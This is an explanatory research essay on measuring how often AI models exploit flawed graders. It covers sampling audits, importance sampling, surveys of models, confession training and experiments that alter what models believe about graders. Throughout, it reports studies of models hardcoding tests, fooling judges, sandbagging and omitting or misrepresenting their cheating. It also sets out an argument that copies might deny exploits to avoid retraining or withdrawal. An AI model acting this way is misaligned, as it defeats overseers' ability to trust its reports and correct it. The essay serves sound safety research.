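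If reviewers find no exploits in n random transcripts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, a result called the rule of three. At a true rate of p, the chance that the sample contains no exploits is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. For 2,000 transcripts, the upper limit is 0.15% if reviewers catch every exploit and about 0.43% if they catch only 35%. At the higher rate, a developer with 10 million transcripts would have about 43,000 exploits, and an audit of 2,000 would still find none about one time in 20.

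Sheahan and Carroll apply the same reasoning to their 100,000 conversations, which would have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million transcripts and a detector that missed no cases. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method of simulating real use also loses resolution as events become rarer.

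Importance sampling can estimate low probabilities from fewer samples. Researchers alter a model so that it misbehaves more often, then weight each case by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model cheats in one attempt in ten, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to produce each of those cases, the estimated rate for the original is one in 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method to estimate how often a model gives harmful replies to a given question, and alters the model by changing its internal activity.

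EleutherAI tried importance sampling on reward exploitation itself. Its researchers gradually trained an open model, GPT-OSS-20b, to exploit flawed coding tests, and saved copies along the way. They trained a separate copy to cheat and used the opening words of its reasoning to prompt the model under study. At the earliest stage, importance sampling gave an estimate of about three exploits per billion attempts. Running the model about 10,000 times without these prompts gave about three per 10,000, though this figure is based on very few exploits. Late in training, importance sampling gave an impossible estimate of 110%, when the measured rate was 44%.

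The early estimates were too low partly because the prompts steered the model towards deliberate cheating. Of 56 exploits at one early stage, 62.5% involved reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass", and many looked accidental. Importance sampling works badly when the altered model reaches the behaviour by an unusual route, because that model rarely produces the cases that matter most to the estimate.

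The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend across early copies of the model perfectly separated the types of exploit that later became common from those that did not. But there were only 16 cases, and most of the cases where the exploit did not become common came from models trained on unrelated material, which made the prediction easier. The method also needs examples of each exploit, so it can't be used to predict types that nobody has thought of.

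Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from small samples in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure the probability that each question will produce a given behaviour, even if that probability is tiny, then study the ten riskiest questions. The negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions produces the behaviour once in 10⁸ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10⁶. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. At the same rate, it would fall to 4.5 for 10,000 questions and about 3.4 for 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 questions should produce the behaviour about once in 2,400 attempts.

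The researchers used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. They did not test reward exploitation, they assumed that later questions would be of the same kind as the earlier ones, and they extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. Each forecast depends on ten questions, so it can change considerably with the sample.

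Measuring reward exploitation this way would require repeating each task many times, which takes little compute for a short question but a lot for a day of software work. Researchers would also need a reliable way to recognise the exploitation.

### Re-reading old transcripts

A developer could store a random sample of transcripts and check it again when better detectors become available, much as laboratories retest Olympic samples. Suppose an audit finds 30 exploits in 2,000 transcripts, and two years later a better method confirms those 30 and finds 45 more. The original reviewers caught at most 30 of 75, or 40%, and the estimated prevalence would rise from 1.5% to at least 3.75%. Because the sample was random, the new estimate would apply to all the work from which the sample was drawn.

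Re-reading would also make trends easier to interpret. If the detected rate doubles between 2026 and 2028, exploits may have become more common or detectors may have improved. Running the 2028 detector on both years' samples would remove most of that ambiguity, but not all of it, because the detector may recognise the exploits of one generation of models better than those of another.

CAISI and Anthropic have searched stored transcripts for misconduct, but neither used a random sample to estimate how common reward exploitation is in real work. A later audit could make that estimate only if developers kept the files, tests and model version along with each transcript, since the text alone may not show whether a reported result was real. They would also need permission to keep private conversations for years. If users could opt out, the remaining sample might contain less of the confidential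 or unusual work in which exploits are hardest to detect.

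## Asking AI systems and varying what they believe about graders

Auditing transcripts takes thousands of hours of skilled work, whereas a developer could ask an AI system in seconds whether it had exploited a flaw. But a system that cheated may deny it, as an athlete who doped might. A developer could therefore try randomized response, which uses chance to keep any single answer from revealing whether the system cheated.

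The developer could reuse the design of the 2011 doping surveys, replacing the doping question with one about whether the model had passed the check by exploiting a flaw. The model would answer the survey at the end of each task, while the record of its work was still in the conversation, and each run would count as one respondent. If 2% of runs contained exploits, the survey would need about 17 times as many runs as a direct question for the same precision, but extra questions take little compute.

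The harder problem is that a language model may not be a suitable respondent. Randomized response requires someone who knows what they did and fears that others will find out. They must also follow the instructions, trust that the method protects them and be able to make a random choice in private.

### Whether models know what they did

When models cheat, their reasoning often includes evidence that they recognised it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven models on 20 small programming tasks in which, as in ImpossibleBench, one test contradicted the instructions. Five of the models cheated, in a total of 467 runs. In 97% of those runs, two AI judges agreed that the model had recognised the contradiction in its reasoning. In 34%, the model had called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

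These contradictions were easy to see, but a model can't report an exploit it never noticed. Models may also regard an exploit as legitimate. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, but on some other tasks it reliably said its exploits were what users wanted.

Asking a model what it would do is much less useful. METR found that models disavow cheating when asked and then cheat. In Ozer and Nti's study, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 103 of its 120 programming runs.

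Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested such predictions on nine kinds of behaviour, including reward hacking. They measured how often each of 12 model entries (some were the same model with and without reasoning) misbehaved in different situations, then checked how well various predictions tracked those rates. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

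| Source of the prediction | Reward hacking | Average, all nine |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, with the questions | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves, with the questions | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.89 | 0.53 |

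Models predicted the behavior of AI agents in general about as well as their own. For reward hacking, this is weak evidence that they lack self-knowledge, because only about 10% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model. Most of it came from situations that made all of them more likely to hack. Still, going by the last row, a developer who wants to know which tasks lead to cheating would learn more from testing other models than from asking its own model.

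The correlations concern which situations produce more misbehaviour, not how much there is overall. Self-reports of the overall level were also biased, with models giving rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent.

Other research on models' self-knowledge gives mixed results, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained on examples of insecure code could state that their code was insecure, without having been trained to describe it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models, but that this does not show awareness of their own processing. A survey is therefore more reliable when it asks about a task the model has just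 finished than when it asks about the model's habits.

### Random choices in private

Language models are poor at choosing at random. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that they can describe a fair coin but produce biased results when asked to simulate one, and that the bias changes with the wording of the request. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the language also mattered, as several models split their coin tosses almost evenly in one language but gave nearly the same answer every time in another.

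A biased draw could ruin the estimate. The survey formula assumes that two thirds of runs get the question about exploits. If the true exploit rate is 2% and the model always answers honestly, the results for different draws are:

| Actual chance of drawing the exploit question | Share answering "yes" | Estimated exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 67%, as planned | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 21.2% | 6.8% |
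| 50% | 26.0% | 14.0% |
| 100% | 2.0% | −22.0% |

Developers could measure the bias by repeating the draw thousands of times, as long as they used the survey's exact wording and language. They could also let the model use a random number generator. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that strong models can produce reasonably random numbers with such a tool, or by working through a generator's steps in their reasoning.

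Neither solution keeps the draw private. An athlete in Daegu could think of a friend's birthday and tell nobody, but a model's tool calls and written reasoning go into a transcript that the developer stores. An outside organisation could supply the random number and promise to delete it, but the model could not verify the deletion, and the developer would still have the transcript of the work.

A model may therefore have little reason to trust the protection. Many models also recognise when they are being tested, so a promise of secrecy might prompt whatever answer the model associates with doing well on tests. Asking again in different words would not show whether the model believed the promise.

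Following instructions is probably the easiest condition to meet. Models don't rush through a survey to get back to something else, and a developer can check whether a model follows the instructions by running the survey on transcripts with planted exploits and on transcripts known to be honest. But all the runs come from one model, so the same misunderstanding could recur in thousands of them.

### List experiments on language models

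The unmatched count technique, also called a list experiment, is one indirect design that needs no random choice by the respondent. It compares counts from lists with and without a sensitive statement. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The basic list had two true statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals", and two false ones. The sensitive statements were that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. Each model answered each version 100 times.

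All three models' counts rose when the list included mass surveillance, and Claude's and Gemini's also rose for the other three topics. When Chupilkin asked direct yes-or-no questions instead, Claude approved of nothing, and the other two approved only of mass surveillance. Adding the false statement that the Sun rises in the west did not change the counts, so the models were not simply giving higher numbers for longer lists.

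However, a model's answer to the sensitive statement was easy to infer from its count. A model that knows basic science should agree with exactly two of the four original statements, so a count of three means that it also agreed with the sensitive one. Researchers who use lists with people avoid this by including statements that are true of some respondents and not of others. The higher approval may therefore come from the form of the question, for example because developers have trained models not to answer "yes" to such statements. Consistent with this, the models also expressed some agreement with more of the statements when they could answer directly on a scale from 0 to 100.

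The experiment also measured opinions, not past conduct. A list about conduct might combine "I exploited a flaw in the test" with harmless statements such as "I ran the tests more than five times". But a developer with the transcript could check which harmless statements were true and subtract those from the count.

Blandfort and Pawar used a list experiment to ask smaller models about their behaviour. It revealed nothing more where direct self-reports had failed, although it was large enough to detect a meaningful effect. Fear of exposure therefore seems unlikely to explain those failures, unless the models did not treat the list as protection. Nobody seems to have published a randomized-response survey of a language model, about reward exploitation or anything else.

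### The group-consequence objection

Even a survey that met all these conditions might not make a model more honest. The argument runs as follows:

1. Randomized response hides which respondents broke the rules but reveals how many did.
2. It therefore removes the fear of personal punishment, but not the fear of what a high group rate will lead to.
3. If a developer finds a high rate of exploits, it may retrain, restrict or withdraw that version of the model. This affects every copy, whether or not that copy cheated.
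4. A model with a motive to avoid those consequences therefore keeps most of its motive to deny exploits.

The group rate matters so much here because copies of a model behave alike. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) tested 44 model versions on the same impossible programming tasks. The version explained 44% of the variance in cheating, while the task and the pressure on the model explained only 5%. A high rate therefore mostly reflects the version, which is also what the developer would change.

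Copies of a model may also all lie in the same way, because a tendency to deny would be present in every copy. In the Daegu survey, by contrast, one extra "yes" would have raised the doping estimate by about an eighth of a percentage point, so no athlete could do much alone to protect the sport's reputation. If the copies of a model answered the harmless question honestly but always said "no" to the question about exploits, a sixth of all answers would be "yes" and the estimated rate would be exactly zero. An honest model that never cheats would produce the same results.

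Athletes can have group motives too. Petróczi and colleagues suggest that some athletes, even clean ones, may choose safe answers to protect their country or sport. But athletes' interests also conflict. A clean athlete might welcome a high estimate if it led to tougher tests for rivals, whereas no copy of a model gains when the developer withdraws that version.

### Whether present models have that motive

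The objection assumes that a model's answers depend on what happens to its version, but there is little evidence of this in current models. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, a warning that failing agents would be shut down and replaced left the cheating rate of the three main cheating models almost unchanged, at 67% compared with 68% without it. Repeated criticism for failure raised the rate to 86%. The experiment gives no sign that a threat of replacement strongly affects these models, though it does not show how they would answer a survey.

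Some models also admit exploits readily. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) collected 55 runs in which Anthropic's Claude models had cheated on impossible programming tasks. When asked afterward to report what they had changed, why, and anything the user should know, the models named the cheat in all 55 reports. Without such a request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52 cheats, but they mostly wrote no text for the user, so they may have left the cheats out only because nobody had asked.

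Other models disclose less of their cheating. In the 467 cheating runs that Ozer and Nti studied, the final reports disclosed the exploit at least partly in 55% and explained it clearly in 30%. In 34%, the model had recognised the conflict, but its report either omitted the conflict or misrepresented the code. That share was 82% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and zero for Kimi K3. No model cheated in both studies, and the requests for a report differed, so the difference in disclosure could come from the models or from the requests.

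These results leave randomized response with a narrow use. It could help when a model expects a penalty for the particular run, as might happen in training, where each run receives its own reward. If a model has no motive to deny exploits, a direct question works as well and gives a more precise estimate. If it denies them to protect its version as a whole, hiding individual answers removes little of that motive.

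### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to remove that penalty without hiding the answers, in an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After giving its main answer, the model is instructed to write a confession that lists the answer's objectives, states whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never changes the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for cheating and receive another for admitting it.

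In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect this to favour the truth even when both graders have flaws. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then gives the higher expected reward. Afterwards, the model could deny cheating and perhaps fool the confession grader half the time too. But it can easily point to the line of code that cheats, so an honest confession should convince the confession grader more than half the time and earn more reward on average than a denial.

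A small experiment supports this. The model had to write sentences of set lengths. A weak AI judge, which was bad at counting words, scored both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. Meanwhile, its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures to comply.

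In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports an average false negative rate of 4.4%. This is the share of all cases in which the model broke its instructions and did not confess, not the share of violations it left out. To get the latter:

share of violations missed = 4.4% ÷ share of cases with a violation

The 4.4% figure means the model left out about 9% of the violations if half the cases contained one, and 44% if only a tenth did. Judging how well the model detects violations therefore requires knowing how common they were.

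OpenAI attributes nearly all the misses to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. This suggests that few of the misses were deliberate lies, but a count that leaves out unnoticed exploits is still too low. In later tests, Barak and colleagues found that confession training generally made models more likely to admit bad behaviour, except for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Many of the failures to confess sandbagging were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid triggering a rule against its release.

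The researchers also warn that a model may honestly answer the questions it receives but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. When work has no answer key, a reviewer can check a flaw the model admits by looking at it, but checking a claim that nothing else is wrong takes as much effort as auditing the whole task.

Developers could still use confessions to make random audits more efficient. They could audit random samples of runs with and without a confession, then weight the results as tax agencies do. Auditing the runs without a confession would show how many exploits go unconfessed, except for those the reviewers also miss.

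### Other incentives and reports by other models

Confession training already gives models an incentive to tell the truth. The Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predict, would probably work worse. If every copy answered "no" and predicted that every other copy would too, each would score log(1 ÷ 1), or zero, so they would lose no points by denying exploits together. The proof that honest answers earn the highest expected score assumes that everyone else answers honestly, and copies of one model are unusually likely to break that assumption together.

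Developers could instead ask one model about another's work. Surveys that ask researchers about their colleagues can count the same offender several times, but asking a model about a particular transcript avoids this. The model is then acting as an AI judge, with its own sensitivity and specificity.

Specificity may be the greater problem. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), three open models used a verified record to judge whether a reporter was honest or lying. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen caught every liar but accused honest reporters 38% of the time in one condition and 58% in another. If a judge with the 38% error rate reviewed a set of runs in which 2% contained exploits, only about 5% of its accusations would be correct. A judge from the same family as the first model might also share its blind spots.

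### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can study a model's motives experimentally, without relying on what it says about them. When a grader rewards what users want, a model that does what users want behaves identically to one that does what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by training models to believe that graders and other people wanted different things. The team came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI.

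They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model trained on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals in which the grader preferred single quotes and users preferred double. Another copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each side wanted, not how AI systems behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

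gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers double quotes

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users. The method works only if the model believes that the grader and the users want conflicting things. When the researchers changed beliefs about only one party, models sometimes inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers changed these beliefs through training instead of a written instruction because a model might recognise the instruction as a test.

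To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but in three of four evaluations the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit coding tests. On one style choice, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

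Højmark and colleagues then examined o3 at four stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities, which included no safety training. On average, its tendency to follow the grader grew during training, while its preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

They also tested early and late versions on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. In one set of documents the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other the roles were reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

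| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Compared with that baseline, believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest, while believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make it less honest. A similar difference appeared in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

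### Why the gap is not a prevalence

The 87% describes an altered model on a task designed to force a choice, so it says little about how often o3 exploits rewards in ordinary use. That also depends on how often the work offers an opportunity:

exploit rate = share of tasks with an exploitable flaw × chance that the model exploits it

Suppose a model exploits 80% of the flaws it encounters. If 1% of tasks have a flaw, 0.8% of its runs will contain an exploit, and if 30% do, 24% will. Changing what a model believes about its grader doesn't measure how often real tasks have flaws or how often the model exploits them.

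The gap can also be smaller than the exploit rate. For example, a model that has learned to skip difficult tests regardless of what it believes about graders would exploit rewards and still have a gap near zero. Similarly, people's response to the Danish warning letters was evidence of deliberate underreporting but did not measure the total.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, mostly short programming problems. Their evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one model. They compared only a few named parties, so something they left out, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, might influence behaviour more than the grader does. A small gap could also mean that the model had not absorbed the documents. Future models might recognise that someone had altered their beliefs.

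Researchers could use the same approach to test the group-consequence objection. They could teach one copy of a model that developers withdraw versions with many admitted exploits, and another that admissions have no effect on the version. They would then ask both copies about runs whose exploits they already knew. If the copies admitted exploits equally often, the objection would be much weaker for that model. If the first copy admitted fewer, developers would have direct evidence that its beliefs about the consequences can bias a survey.
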